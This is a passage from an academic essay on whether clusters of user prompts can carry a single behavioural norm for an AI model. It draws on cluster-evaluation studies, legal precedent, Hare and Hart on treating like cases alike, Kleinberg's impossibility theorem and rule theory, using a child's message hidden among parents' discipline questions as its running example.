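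Someone asked to check a cluster's title may just agree with it. In *PROXANN*, Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) designed a test in which people have to work out the category themselves, much as a panel would. Each participant works through one cluster or topic in three steps.

In the label step, the participant reads seven documents and 15 typical words from the cluster and writes a label for what they have in common. In the fit step, the participant rates seven new documents from 1 ("No, it doesn't fit") to 5 ("Yes, it fits"). The new documents vary in how closely the software tied them to the cluster, and a control document with almost no connection to the cluster always appears. In the rank step, the participant ranks the documents by how well they represent the category.

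The first seven documents people read affect every later step. People who see only the most typical documents tend to form too narrow a category, such as "banning AR-15s" instead of "gun control", so Hoyle and colleagues sample more widely. A panel that read only prompts 1 to 3 would likewise write too narrow a norm, one for parents who want to be firm.

The study used Wikipedia articles and summaries of bills from the US Congress. It compared MALLET, a classic topic model, with a newer neural one (CTM) and with BERTopic, which clusters embeddings and so is closest to Clio. For each method and collection, at least four people worked on each of eight topics. The table gives their average agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement.

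| Documents | Source of the groups | Fit | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | MALLET | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| | CTM | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| | BERTopic | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| | Existing category labels | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Bills | MALLET | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| | CTM | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| | BERTopic | 0.32 | 0.34 |

Participants agreed strongly on the reference groups, which were based on existing labels. This suggests that the task is clear and that low agreement elsewhere reflects poor groups. Hoyle and colleagues found that topics with low agreement tended to be too broad or to mix several themes. However, agreement varied a lot between topics, and they advise against using alpha to rank the methods. The low agreement on bills is a warning for anyone clustering specialized prompts, because participants often disagreed about what belonged even though they all had college degrees.

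The instructions probably raised agreement somewhat. Participants were told to "give the answers you think most other people would agree with", and those whose rankings correlated well with everyone else's earned a $1.50 bonus. This is reasonable for finding a shared category, but it would be a mistake in a study of norms, where people need to say what they themselves think is right.

### Agreeing on the topic but not on the answer

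The main objection to the recognition view is that people can agree on what a prompt is about and still disagree on how to answer it. Prompt 8 asks whether a parent can crush a tablet into a boy's yogurt without telling him. Everyone would agree that it belongs under medication. But some people would think the deception harmless if a doctor prescribed the tablet, while others would object whatever the boy's age, and a good cluster title doesn't resolve that disagreement. Topic may still carry some moral information, which researchers have looked for in dilemmas posted on Reddit, but none of the tests above measures it.

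The limited evidence suggests that people agree less when they judge something other than topic. In *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025), two people labeled the emotions in short texts with a kappa of only 0.39. If emotion separates a curious user from a distressed one, readers may miss the difference even when they have the full text. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers judged whether a chatbot had completed the user's request in 300 conversations, with a kappa of 0.25. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they mostly disagreed about conversations with no real task, such as those in which the user only said hello.

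People can also recognize more than one partition of the same texts. El Assadi and colleagues asked two people to sort 30 texts into groups of their own making. The two partitions had an ARI of 0.91 on a set of texts about cities but about 0 on academic papers, even though both people were experienced in language technology and presumably thought their own groups sensible. The twelve prompts about a child can be sorted by subject, by whether a parent or a child is writing, or by whether the user wants a fact or advice. People would recognize all three partitions, but only the one by writer is sure to separate prompt 4 from the parents' questions.

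A defender could reply that the tests check for topics when they should check for norms, and that this is easy to change. In ProxAnn's label step, people could write a norm instead of a topic by answering the question "What should the model care about when it answers messages like these?" In the fit step, they would read new prompts from the same cluster and rate how well their norm suits each one. Someone who had written "Help the parent set firm, fair limits" after reading prompts 1 to 3 would presumably give prompt 4 the lowest rating, which would reveal the problem that the title check missed. The participants would need to see full prompts and give their own opinions.

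If people write similar norms for a cluster but give some of its prompts low ratings, the cluster is probably too broad. If they write conflicting norms, the cluster may still be sound but cover a topic on which people's values differ, in which case splitting it wouldn't help.

### Language models as judges

All of this takes a lot of human time, so later systems often use a language model instead. Cohen and colleagues used one for their intruder test and for a test that matched texts to cluster descriptions. They used human raters only to compare two partitions side by side. The raters saw a few clusters from each partition, with a few examples per cluster.

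Hoyle and colleagues provide the best evidence that this can work. They gave their three steps to six language models and compared each model with the human participants. For every document, they left out one participant and checked whether the model's answer or that participant's was closer to the other participants' answers. The score estimates the probability that the model does at least as well as a randomly chosen person. GPT-4o scored 0.56 for fit and 0.68 for rank on Wikipedia, and 0.65 and 0.71 on the bills. The smallest Llama model scored only 0.22 for fit on Wikipedia. Results for whole topics were less clear, with several models below 0.5 on Wikipedia. Hoyle and colleagues conclude that the best models are statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator, under a test that gives the model a small allowance. Newer models may well do better.

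A model that matches one annotator can't replace a group of them. Hoyle and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their method, since disagreement among several people is a strong sign of a bad cluster. The test may even favor a model that leaves out this disagreement, because a model that always gave the typical answer would be closer to the group than most individuals are. Running the same model five times, as the study did, doesn't substitute for asking five people with different views.

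The judge's independence also matters. Cohen and colleagues warn of bias when the same model writes the cluster descriptions and judges them, and they added judges from other model families for their side-by-side comparisons. Another model won't help if it reads the same summaries, because it can't detect that a child wrote prompt 4 from a summary that omits this. On the advice-seeking prompts in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, the model's agreement with each human (kappa) was about 0.61, below the 0.72 between the two humans. With 25 topics, the model's agreement with each human fell to between 0.55 and 0.57.

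Language models can therefore reasonably replace people in checking topics, titles and obvious intruders, provided that people check a sample of their verdicts. They can't replace the panel in judging which norm is right or whether people would accept it, because the norm is supposed to rest on what people think. They could still make the panel's work much easier by reading every prompt in a cluster in full, which no panel has time for, and picking out those that seem to need a different answer from the rest.

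## The view that a sound partition is one whose members call for the same judgment

On the same-judgment view, a cluster is a proper unit for a norm only if no member differs from the others in a morally relevant way. A feature is morally relevant if it gives a reason to judge a case differently from an otherwise similar one. By this standard, prompt 4 makes the discipline cluster unsound. It is about discipline at home, like the parents' questions around it, but it needs a different answer because the writer is the child in the locked room. The fact that the father turns the key rather than the mother is not morally relevant.

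### Like cases and relevant differences

The moral argument for letting one judgment cover many cases comes from the philosopher R. M. Hare. In *Freedom and reason*, Hare (1963) argued that a judgment about one case commits the speaker to the same judgment about relevantly similar cases, a property he called universalizability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* recounts his main example. A owes money to B, who owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. B can decide to imprison A without contradicting himself. But if B says that he *ought* to do it, he relies on a principle under which C ought to imprison B, and he is unlikely to accept that. He can't reject that conclusion on the ground that he is B and not A, because a difference of identity alone is never relevant.

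The same reasoning supports norms for groups of prompts. If firm, fair limits are the right advice for the parent in prompt 1, they are right for every parent whose situation is relevantly the same, and the panel doesn't have to read all of those parents' messages. But the argument applies only to groups whose members are relevantly alike. Universalizability rules out few grounds for a distinction other than names, so B could still look for a general feature that sets him apart from A.

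Hare's check on such excuses is to reverse the roles. Panelists who think the discipline norm suits prompt 4 can ask whether they would want the model to follow it if they were the child. The check also covers people who never wrote to the model, such as the boy in prompt 8 whose parent wants to hide a tablet in his yogurt. It can't settle every dispute. Hare conceded in 1963 that a "fanatic" could pass the test by sincerely accepting prison for himself for the sake of an ideal. He later tried to solve this problem by counting ideals as preferences to be weighed equally with everyone else's, but many philosophers doubted that the meaning of "ought" was enough to justify this.

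The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart was more cautious about how far such a principle goes. In *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he wrote that "Treat like cases alike" remains "an empty form" until someone establishes which resemblances and differences are relevant. He paired it with "treat different cases differently" and gave the example of the law of murder, which would be unjust if it treated red-haired murderers differently from others, and equally unjust if it treated the insane the same as the sane. A partition can likewise go wrong by separating prompts that are relevantly alike or by joining prompts that are not.

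Hart thought that the purpose of a law sometimes makes clear which features are relevant. If a law is meant to relieve poverty, the claimants' need is relevant. Likewise, an answer to prompt 6 is meant to give a safe dose of ibuprofen, so the child's age and weight matter and the parent's tone mostly doesn't. In other areas, he wrote, the criteria vary with people's basic moral outlook, and the disagreement may be irreconcilable. Prompt 7, about a girl of 15 who doesn't want antidepressants, is probably such a case. Panelists who think a 15-year-old's refusal should carry real weight will want to separate prompt 7 from the same question about a seven-year-old, while others will want to keep the two together. Their disagreement about the partition comes from a moral disagreement, so a better embedding model wouldn't resolve it.

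### Testing a difference against an earlier case

People can often judge a clear case without a complete list of relevant features. Casuistry, an old method of moral reasoning, starts from such cases. The ethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin defended it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), and Jonsen later described the method in *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*. The casuist places a new case in a series of similar ones and compares it with a paradigm case, whose verdict is clear. The similarities and differences guide the judgment.

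In the discipline cluster, prompt 1 could be the paradigm. A parent wants a boy to turn off his game, and nobody is at risk. Prompt 3 is a little further away because a month's grounding may be too harsh, and prompt 4 is at the far end. K-means also compares every prompt with a central point, but that point is an average of embeddings rather than a case chosen for its clear verdict. A prompt can be very close to it and still need the opposite answer.

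Courts have the most developed procedure for making these comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that a judgment typically contains the facts, the disputed question of law, the court's reasoning, its ruling and the result for the parties. The proposition of law that binds later courts is the *ratio decidendi*, or ratio. Judges rarely state it in a fixed form, so later lawyers have to infer it from the whole judgment.

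The hard part is deciding how generally to describe the facts. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer that a friend had bought her. The opaque bottle contained a decomposing snail. The House of Lords decided by three to two that she could sue the manufacturer, although she had no contract with him. The case could be a precedent about drinks, about anything people consume, or about any product that can injure someone if its maker is careless. A court's reasoning usually supports one level over the others, but not always. According to a paper by Justice Edelman on the Supreme Court of Western Australia's website, another court, the Privy Council, put the ratio of *Donoghue* into words a little more than three years later.

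A later court must either follow a precedent or distinguish it by pointing to a difference that justifies another result. In the encyclopedia's example, a trustee wrongly gives away property that he holds for someone else. The court rules that the recipient must return it because she received trust property, the transfer was a breach of trust, and she paid nothing. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing but has since used the property as security for a loan, and the court may let her keep it. Distinguishing a precedent has two formal limits. The new ruling must keep all the factors in the precedent's ratio and add at least one, and it must still produce the old result on the old facts.

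These limits are too weak to exclude silly distinctions. Suppose prompt 1 is the precedent, with the ratio "when a parent asks how to respond to a child's misbehavior, help the parent set firm, fair limits". Someone could distinguish prompt 3 because the child is a girl. The new ruling would keep the old factors, add one and leave prompt 1 as it was, so it would satisfy both limits.

One of the accounts of precedent described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes it by adding a further requirement. On this account, each precedent is a decision about the balance of reasons in a particular case, and a later court has to accept that the decision was right. The court can depart from it only if a new fact gives a better reason against the old result than the old facts did, and it can't rely on anything already present in the earlier case. The girl's sex gives no such reason. Her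 age, 14 rather than ten, does give a reason, but it bears on how strict the limits should be, which the word "fair" in the norm already covers. So prompt 3 follows prompt 1.

Prompt 4 doesn't call for the same judgment as prompt 1. If the ratio specifies that a parent is asking, it doesn't cover prompt 4. If the ratio is about "family disputes over rules at home", which is roughly how a topic cluster describes it, it does cover prompt 4, and the panel has to distinguish that prompt from prompt 1. The panel can easily do so, because the writer of prompt 4 is the person being punished and the punishment may be dangerous. Both facts are strong reasons against simply backing the parent, and neither was present in prompt 1.

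No list of such differences is ever complete. Hart wrote in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, another chapter of the same book, that the class of legally relevant differences "can never be exhaustively determined". Particularists go further and doubt that any feature counts in the same way in every case. A developer could tell the summarizing model to record the writer's age, the writer's role and any sign of danger, and the summary could still omit something important that nobody thought to ask for. People therefore have to read some of the prompts in full.

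Lawyers also look for relevant differences by inventing cases. *Case-based reasoning and law* (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2006) describes HYPO, a program from the 1980s that generated arguments about trade secrets by comparing real precedents. HYPO compared cases along dimensions, such as the number of times a company had disclosed its supposed secret, with more disclosures weakening the company's claim. It could then make a case more extreme along a dimension. A panel could do the same with prompt 3 by changing the month's grounding to a weekend, a summer or a year. If support for the parent drops sharply at some point, severity is a relevant feature, even though all the versions have the same topic.

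Rissland and colleagues also warn that similarity can depend on a person's viewpoint and on the outcome they want. A developer who wants to pay for fewer norms has a motive to judge prompts alike. The people who judge the differences should therefore not benefit from a small number of clusters.

### Norm fit and its two failures

The same-judgment view becomes measurable through norm fit, the degree to which people judge that a cluster's norm is right for a given member. If $a$ of $m$ people call norm $N$ right for prompt $x$, its fit is

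$$f(x,N) = \frac{a}{m}$$

Suppose 20 people judge the discipline norm, and 19, 18 and 17 of them say it is right for prompts 1, 2 and 3, but only one says so for prompt 4. The average fit is 0.69, which is low enough to notice. In a larger cluster, the average would hide the problem. If 149 prompts have a fit of 0.90 and a single message from a frightened child has a fit of 0.05, the average is 0.894. The view requires the norm to be right for every member, so the lowest scores are more informative than the average. Someone still has to read the lowest-scoring prompts, because a low score can also come from a confusing message or a careless rater.

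A misfit is a member for which the norm is wrong, and some misfits are much worse than others. Suppose the medication cluster has the norm "Take the child's objections seriously and involve the doctor". That suits prompts 5, 7 and 8 reasonably well. In prompt 6, the parent only wants to know how many hours to leave between doses of ibuprofen, and the child hasn't objected to anything. A model that followed the norm closely might irritate the parent with a lecture or delay a simple answer. In prompt 4, following the wrong norm could send a child back to a dangerous parent with advice on how to behave. A count of misfits would treat these two alike, so the panel should also record how much harm the wrong norm would do.

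Norm fit can also fail at an idle boundary, which separates two clusters that need the same norm. Suppose a finer partition splits trouble at school into conflicts with classmates (prompts 9 and 10) and difficulties in class (prompts 11 and 12). The boundary between them is idle if the right norm for both is "Find out what the child and the school each say before acting". Each norm may fit every member of its cluster perfectly, so checking fit within clusters can't reveal the problem. The panel has to ask whether the neighboring cluster's norm would fit those members just as well.

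Idle boundaries are usually the less serious failure, because the developer can merge the clusters and lose only the time spent on the second norm. But they become unfair if different panels write the two norms. One panel might favor hearing the child first, and the other backing the school. Parents in relevantly similar situations would then get different advice because of a boundary with no moral basis, much as in Hart's example of the red-haired murderers.

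### How general a description should be

Any two prompts can count as alike or different, depending on how specifically they are described. All twelve prompts are "questions about a child's welfare", but only prompt 1 is about a ten-year-old who won't turn off his game. Universalizability doesn't determine which description to use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare distinguished universal principles from general ones. A universal principle refers to no particular individual, while generality is a matter of degree. A duty to be honest in everything is more general than a duty to be honest as a witness, which is more general than a duty that binds only sworn witnesses, but all three are universal. Likewise, a norm for ten-year-olds with video games is as universal as a norm for all children.

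Constitutional lawyers have argued about this problem for decades. Tribe and Dorf (1990), in *Levels of Generality in the Definition of Rights*, note that the more abstractly a court describes a right it has already protected, the more likely a new claim is to fall under it. Their main example is *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a 1986 case about a Georgia law against sodomy, which Tribe had argued for the losing side. Earlier decisions had protected choices about contraception, marriage and the raising of children. The majority described those decisions as being about family, marriage or procreation, which excluded Hardwick's claim. The dissent described them as protecting people's control over their intimate relationships, which would include his claim. Tribe and Dorf consider both descriptions at least arguably reasonable. Justice David Souter later wrote, in an opinion quoted in *Finding Rights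 Specifically*, that the breadth a judge chooses in stating the competing principles "may be dispositive".

Philosophers of knowledge call a similar difficulty the generality problem. On one theory, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. When a woman recognizes her brother across a dark street, the process can be described as eyesight, eyesight in poor light, or recognition of a familiar face, and these are reliable to different degrees. No one can use the theory to judge her belief until they choose one of these descriptions.

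Tribe and Dorf add that generality has more than one dimension. The majority's right in *Hardwick*, the right to decide whether to have a child, would cover the use of a sperm bank. The dissent's right was broader on the facts of the case, but it wouldn't cover a sperm bank because no intimate relationship is involved. The discipline cluster is likewise narrow in topic but broad in who is writing. Increasing the number of clusters adds distinctions without determining which ones, so it might divide this cluster into games, hitting and curfews without ever separating the children from the parents.

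Norm fit can't choose the granularity either. Let $F(C)$ be the average fit of cluster $C$ under the best single norm for it:

$$F(C) = \max_N \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} f(x,N)$$

If the developer splits $C$ into two clusters, both can keep the old norm, so their combined average fit is at least as high as before. If a better norm exists for either cluster, the average fit rises. The best possible fit therefore never falls as clusters are divided, and it reaches its maximum when every prompt has its own cluster and norm. The only remaining misfits then come from people who disagree about a single prompt, such as the one about the tablet in the yogurt.

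That perfect score is useless. If ten people each spent 15 minutes on every norm, norms for a million separate prompts would take 2.5 million hours, compared with 16,750 hours for 6,700 clusters. The norms would also give no guidance on the next prompt. Tribe and Dorf make this complaint about judges who treated each medium of communication as having its own law. They ask whether compact discs would need a different law from phonograph records. A judge who has only the law of billboards has no guidance when a new medium appears, just as a norm for ten-year-olds with video games gives no guidance on a nine-year-old with a phone.

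The opposite extreme, a single cluster with the norm "Do what is best for everyone affected", also achieves a near-perfect fit, because hardly anyone would call that norm wrong for any of the twelve prompts. But it leaves the real decision to the model. Hart describes laws that work this way, such as a requirement that an industry charge only a "fair rate". The legislature sets the standard, and a later body decides what is fair. He thought this sensible where cases vary too much for a uniform rule. Specific rules work better where one feature nearly always outweighs the rest, as killing does. On that reasoning, messages from children in danger could have a quite specific norm, while questions about screen time could have a looser one.

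Fit therefore needs to be paired with a measure of how much a norm narrows the choice of answers. One option is to write several possible answers to a prompt and count how many the norm rules out. For prompt 3, the answers might be to keep the month's grounding, to shorten it and agree on a curfew, or to let the matter drop. "Firm, fair limits" rules out the last and perhaps the first, while "Do what is best for everyone" rules out none. High fit counts in a partition's favor only if its norms also exclude answers that the model might otherwise give.

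Someone still has to judge how to balance fit, guidance and cost. Justice Antonin Scalia proposed that courts use the most specific level at which they can find a tradition that protects or denies the right. Tribe and Dorf reply that this seemingly neutral method conceals the judge's values instead of removing them. A formula that picks the number of clusters has the same defect if the developer presents it as a moral justification. Tribe and Dorf also argue that the choice of level need not be arbitrary, because judicial opinions usually indicate which facts were essential. A panel could likewise record which facts in a prompt affected its judgment. If every panelist mentions that a parent is writing and none mentions the video game, the norm should cover other kinds of disobedience but not messages from children.

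### Checking clusters without knowing every answer

A skeptic can object that the procedure is circular. To check that all members of a cluster call for the same judgment, people have to know the right judgment about each one, and if they know that, they don't need the cluster.

This would be decisive if they had to judge every member. But they can write the norm after reading some members, then ask other people to judge it on a random sample of the rest. Those people need opinions about individual prompts, not a theory of which features matter. The test prompts must be new, because the prompts that inspired a norm can't show whether it is the right one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025), which compares the work of judges with the training of AI models, notes that past cases may support several rules equally well. Prompts 1 to 3 fit both "Support the parent's authority" and "Help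 the family keep limits that the child can live with". The two norms lead to different judgments only on a case such as prompt 4.

The sample has to be fairly large. If a share $p$ of a cluster's members are misfits, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none of them is about $(1-p)^n$. A developer needs 59 prompts without a misfit to conclude, with 95% confidence, that misfits make up less than 5% of the cluster, and 299 to conclude that they make up less than 1%. A sample of 20 from a cluster of 1,000 prompts would miss all ten messages from endangered children about 82% of the time. So the reply to the skeptic works for common misfits but is weak for rare ones, which may be the most serious. A developer can improve the odds by adding prompts to the sample that seem to come from children or mention physical punishment, but this only helps with dangers someone has already thought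 of.

The order of the questions also matters, because people who see the norm first may interpret the prompt in light of it and overlook what is unusual about the prompt. It is safer to ask them what the model should do about prompt 4 before showing them the norm and asking whether it would lead to the same response.

A misfit among the new prompts doesn't prove that the partition is wrong. Hart gives the example of a rule against vehicles in a park. The people who wrote it were thinking of cars and buses, not an electric toy car, so they hadn't decided how much quiet to give up for a child's pleasure. Similarly, a panel that has read only parents' messages hasn't decided what to do about a child's. It can put the children in a separate cluster, or it can keep the cluster and add "unless the writer is the one being punished" to the norm. Hart insisted that a rule ending in "unless" is still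 a rule. Both remedies give prompt 4 the same answer, provided that the software can identify who is writing. For a rare case, an exception takes less work than a new cluster, but the model then has to detect, in the middle of a conversation, the difference that the clustering missed.

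## The views that boundaries are chosen and that cases should be judged singly

A panel that finds prompt 4 among the parents' messages can either create a new cluster or make an exception, and nothing in the messages makes either resulting partition the true one. People who hold the conventional view think this is normal, while those who hold the case-by-case view think the panel had already made a mistake by attaching a norm to a group.

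### Finding groups and making them

In statistics, Hennig (2015) defends the view that boundaries are chosen. *Clustering strategy and method selection* separates "realist" aims of clustering from "constructive" ones. A biologist who sorts plants into species has a realist aim, because she hopes to find a division that exists whatever her purpose. A company that divides its customers into market segments has a constructive aim, because it needs groups that it can address with different advertisements. These groups can be useful even if customers vary smoothly, with no gaps between groups.

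A developer who attaches norms to clusters is mostly in the company's position. Panels can write only a limited number of norms, so someone has to divide the prompts into a manageable number of groups, whether or not they form groups naturally. Hennig notes that k-means serves many constructive aims well because it heavily penalizes large distances within a cluster, but that it gives little weight to gaps between clusters.

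Researchers who want to find real groupings still have to choose which variables to use. Marx defined social classes by who owns the means of production, but a sociologist could also define them by occupation, education, wealth or patterns of contact. Each definition picks out something real, and the choice of variables determines which classes the analysis can find. In a pipeline like Clio's, the question given to the summarizing model is such a choice.

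Clusters may also miss a real distinction. In Hennig's example, men and women answer an attitude survey alike, so no method could recover the difference between them from those answers. The difference between a parent and a frightened child is also real, but their summaries may be just as hard to tell apart.

Hennig lists 13 characteristics that people may want in a set of clusters, including stability, small differences within clusters, large differences between them, roughly equal sizes, few clusters, and clusters that can each be described by a few variables. Some of these conflict. For example, equal sizes force outliers into distant clusters. Even a single characteristic can require a choice, since "small differences within clusters" could refer to the average difference or the largest one. For norms, the largest matters more, because an average can hide one badly placed message.

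### Three conditions that no method can meet

A theorem from 2002 seems to support the conventional view more strongly. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered any function that takes the distances between items and returns a partition. He set out three conditions that look harmless:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the partition unchanged.
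- Richness: for every possible partition of the items, some set of distances produces it.
- Consistency: if items in the same cluster move closer together and items in different clusters move farther apart, the partition stays the same.

No function meets all three. The proof can be short. Suppose that a function $f$ does meet them, and apply it to the twelve prompts. By richness, there are distances $d_1$ for which $f$ gives every prompt its own cluster, and distances $d_2$ for which it puts all twelve together. Now multiply $d_2$ by a number $c$ so large that the smallest distance in $c\,d_2$ exceeds the largest in $d_1$. Going from $d_1$ to $c\,d_2$ stretches every distance, and under $d_1$ every pair of prompts was in different clusters, so consistency requires the same twelve clusters as before. But scale invariance requires the same result as for $d_2$, which was a single cluster. The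 conditions therefore imply

$$f(d_1) = f(c\,d_2) = f(d_2)$$

although $f(d_1)$ and $f(d_2)$ are different partitions.

Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, argue that the theorem results from how Kleinberg set up the problem, and doesn't show that clustering is impossible to define, as people often assume. Natural methods satisfy any two of his three conditions, and the one that causes the trouble, consistency, is less reasonable than it seems. Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018) explain why in *Clustering Redemption*. Suppose the messages in the discipline cluster draw together into two tight groups, one from parents and one from children. Every distance within the cluster has shrunk or stayed the same, so consistency requires the cluster to stay whole. But a good method should now split it, and the split would protect the child.

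Researchers have dealt with the condition in different ways. Ackerman and Ben-David score partitions instead of defining a function that returns one. They require only that a partition's score not fall when its clusters tighten and separate, so another partition may come to score higher. Cohen-Addad and colleagues require the partition to stay the same only if the best number of clusters hasn't changed. A simple method that links nearest neighbors then meets all the conditions. So does k-means, if the clusters are similar in size and every item is more than 5.3 times as far from any other center as from its own. *Wide Gaps and Clustering Axioms* (2023) keeps the original three conditions and shows that a version of k-means meets them if the gaps between clusters are very large. None of these results helps much when k-means is applied to real conversations, which Tamkin and colleagues describe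 as a continuum.

The theorem is about functions that must work for every possible set of distances, whereas a developer has one set of prompts and a reason for dividing them, so it doesn't show that all partitions are equally good. A developer can also give up richness, since nobody wants a method that might put every prompt in its own cluster. The theorem supports the conventional view only in that someone has to decide which condition to drop. It takes the distances as given, so it has no bearing on whether they correspond to anything morally important.

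### Drawing the regions by hand

If people have to choose the boundaries anyway, they could draw them directly. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this, built at Apple. The paper compares the work to mapmaking, where a mapmaker decides what to include because a map that showed every centimeter of the world would be useless.

Their maps have three layers. The bottom layer holds cases, each of which is a user's input with the model's output. The middle layer holds concepts, such as "medical advice". A designer gives each concept a name, a definition in ordinary language and perhaps some examples, and a language model decides which cases fall under it. The top layer holds policies, which are if-then rules about concepts. For example, if the text contains medical advice and an endorsement, a policy might remove the endorsement and add the source of the advice.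 Other policies block an answer or attach a warning. A case can fall under several concepts, so the concepts don't form a partition, like the moral contexts of a moral graph.

The tool also plots the cases by their embeddings so that designers can browse them, but distances on the plot don't determine which rule applies. The cases tend to bunch together in the middle, so the software adds embeddings of the designers' own concepts to spread them out. The gaps on the finished map therefore come partly from designers' earlier decisions. This would be illegitimate if the map were meant to find boundaries that exist independently of people's choices, but it is reasonable on a map that openly records those choices.

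Lam and colleagues tested the tool with 12 Apple employees who worked on AI safety policy. In hour-long sessions, the participants defined 31 new concepts and wrote 24 rules for an imaginary feature that summarizes emails and text messages. They worked with 400 messages that testers had written to provoke bad summaries. Most of them found the tool helpful, but the study didn't compare their rules with rules written without it, and they all worked for the same company.

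Of the 31 concepts, 28 were ideas that no other participant had. Even people who chose the same word could mean different things by it. One defined bullying by its goal of making someone feel bad, another by its effect on the user's mental health. Lam and colleagues take this variety as a reason to involve many people. The variety also means that twelve designers working alone would have produced twelve different maps, and the answer a user got would depend on which designer made the map.

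The participants could, however, ask for distinctions that the data didn't contain. One of them wrote a rule to block obscenities on devices owned by children, although the messages didn't include who owned the device. K-means can group prompts only by the features it is given, but a designer who reads prompt 4 can define the concept "written by the child concerned" and ask the developer for a way to detect it.

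Applying the chosen boundaries introduces further errors. Lam and colleagues took ten of the participants' concepts and checked 30 cases for each. The language model's decision matched a researcher's in 85.8% of cases. The model found 99.2% of the cases that belonged to a concept, but only 67.2% of the cases it assigned to a concept belonged there. Lam and colleagues accept these false matches because their tool proposes cases for people to review. If a norm took effect automatically, about a third of the answers it governed would be answers to prompts outside the concept. The 99.2% is probably too high, because the researchers checked nearly all the cases that the model had matched to a concept but only about one in 20 of those it had not matched, where any missed cases would be.

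Some of these errors are differences of interpretation. People can reasonably disagree, for example, about what counts as "severe family conditions", one of the ten concepts. Two researchers who labeled the same cases had a kappa of 0.79 with each other, and the model's kappa with them was 0.67 and 0.73. A boundary described in ordinary words is easier to defend than one drawn in an embedding space, but it isn't necessarily more precise.

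The tool can also suggest concepts, which reintroduces some automatic grouping. In a test with a known list of 18 harmful topics, the researchers hid eight and used the tool to look for them. It recovered 40% of the hidden topics in an average run and 72.5% over three runs. It repeatedly missed adult content and conspiracy theories, so a developer who relied on suggestions alone would have left those topics out.

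### Why a rough line can be a good one

Any boundary simple enough to write down will get some cases wrong. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer analyzed these errors in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule rests on a generalization that serves some further purpose. For example, a restaurant bans dogs to spare its customers a nuisance. The ban is over-inclusive because it covers a quiet, well-trained dog, and under-inclusive because it doesn't cover a noisy customer. Schauer argued that following the rule in such cases can still be sensible because other people can rely on it, it saves the effort of judging every dog, and it limits the power of whoever enforces it.

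A crude boundary can be fairer than a subtle test of each case if the people applying the test can abuse it. A voting age of 18 is arbitrary, since some people of 17 understand politics better than many people of 40, and nothing happens on an eighteenth birthday that makes a person fit to vote. But it treats everyone of the same age alike, whereas testing each citizen's competence would depend on officials, who make mistakes and have prejudices. Officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting.

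The Apple participants used three of their 24 rules to correct over-inclusion, for example by allowing summaries that mention a death without graphic detail. They used two, including the one about obscenities on children's devices, to correct under-inclusion.

The defense of the voting age doesn't extend to every boundary, though. Maturity matters for voting, and it generally rises with age. Anyone can find out the voting age in advance, and a legislature has voted for it. An error also does limited harm, because a well-informed 17-year-old has to wait only a year. A k-means boundary between discipline and trouble at school may have none of these advantages. It may follow a difference in vocabulary, users can't see it, nobody voted for it, and a mistake about prompt 4 doesn't correct itself with time.

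The defense also depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose a norm gives the wrong answer to three prompts in 100, while a model judging each prompt without a norm would get five wrong. The norm is better if all the errors are equally harmful. But suppose one of the norm's three errors is in answering a message like prompt 4, which the model would have answered correctly, and that this error does 50 times the harm of an ordinary one. The norm's errors then do as much harm as 52 ordinary errors, compared with five for the model. A rough line is therefore harder to defend for questions about danger than for questions about screen time, unless the developer adds an exception.

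### What a purpose can't justify by itself

An obvious objection to the view that boundaries are chosen is that some purpose can justify any boundary. For example, a developer might want fewer complaints from the parents who pay for the service. Including the children's messages in the discipline cluster serves that purpose, because the cluster's norm favors the parents. This partition would therefore be sound if serving a purpose were enough.

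In *What are the true clusters?*, Hennig (2018) replies that people can't make categories in any way they like. He calls himself a constructivist, by which he means that people make their categories through perception, language and practical activity. But he also borrows from the philosopher of science Hasok Chang the idea that reality is whatever isn't subject to one's will. Researchers choose what they want their clusters to be like, but the data may not provide such clusters. As a statistical adviser, Hennig has often seen people learn from their first results that they had asked for the wrong thing. Some didn't realise that small clusters were useless to them until the method produced some. Others had assumed that the clusters would be related to some outside variable and found that they weren't.

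On this account, researchers must state openly what kind of clusters they want and why, and they must leave room for results that they don't want. They should choose variables that bear on the question, not variables that produce a grouping they would like to promote. If they change their method after seeing the data, they should normally confirm the result on new data. Hennig hopes for agreement on whether a classification is legitimate and useful, not on whether it is the only one possible.

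Both demands apply to clusters of prompts. The resistance comes from the members that the norm doesn't fit. A panel can group all messages about discipline together, but that doesn't make "firm, fair limits" good advice when the child is in a locked room. A developer who has to publish the reasons for a partition will also be reluctant to write that paying parents come first.

But Hennig's reply only partly answers the objection. It rules out hidden motives and wishful thinking, but not a bad purpose that a company states openly and pursues consistently. Hennig was writing about science, where most purposes are harmless and can be left to the researcher. For norms, the purpose must also be one that people on both sides of the boundary could accept, including the child, which is close to what universalizability demands. With that condition, the conventional view moves toward the same-judgment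 view. People can still choose freely, but only among partitions that meet the condition, such as one with a separate cluster for children and one with an exception.

### Reasons that change from case to case

The case-by-case view draws on moral particularism, which opposes the idea that morality depends on general principles. Its best-known defender is the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes several versions. Some particularists say there are no moral principles. Others say we have no good reason to believe in them, that no finite set of them could explain every moral truth, or that people shouldn't be guided by them.

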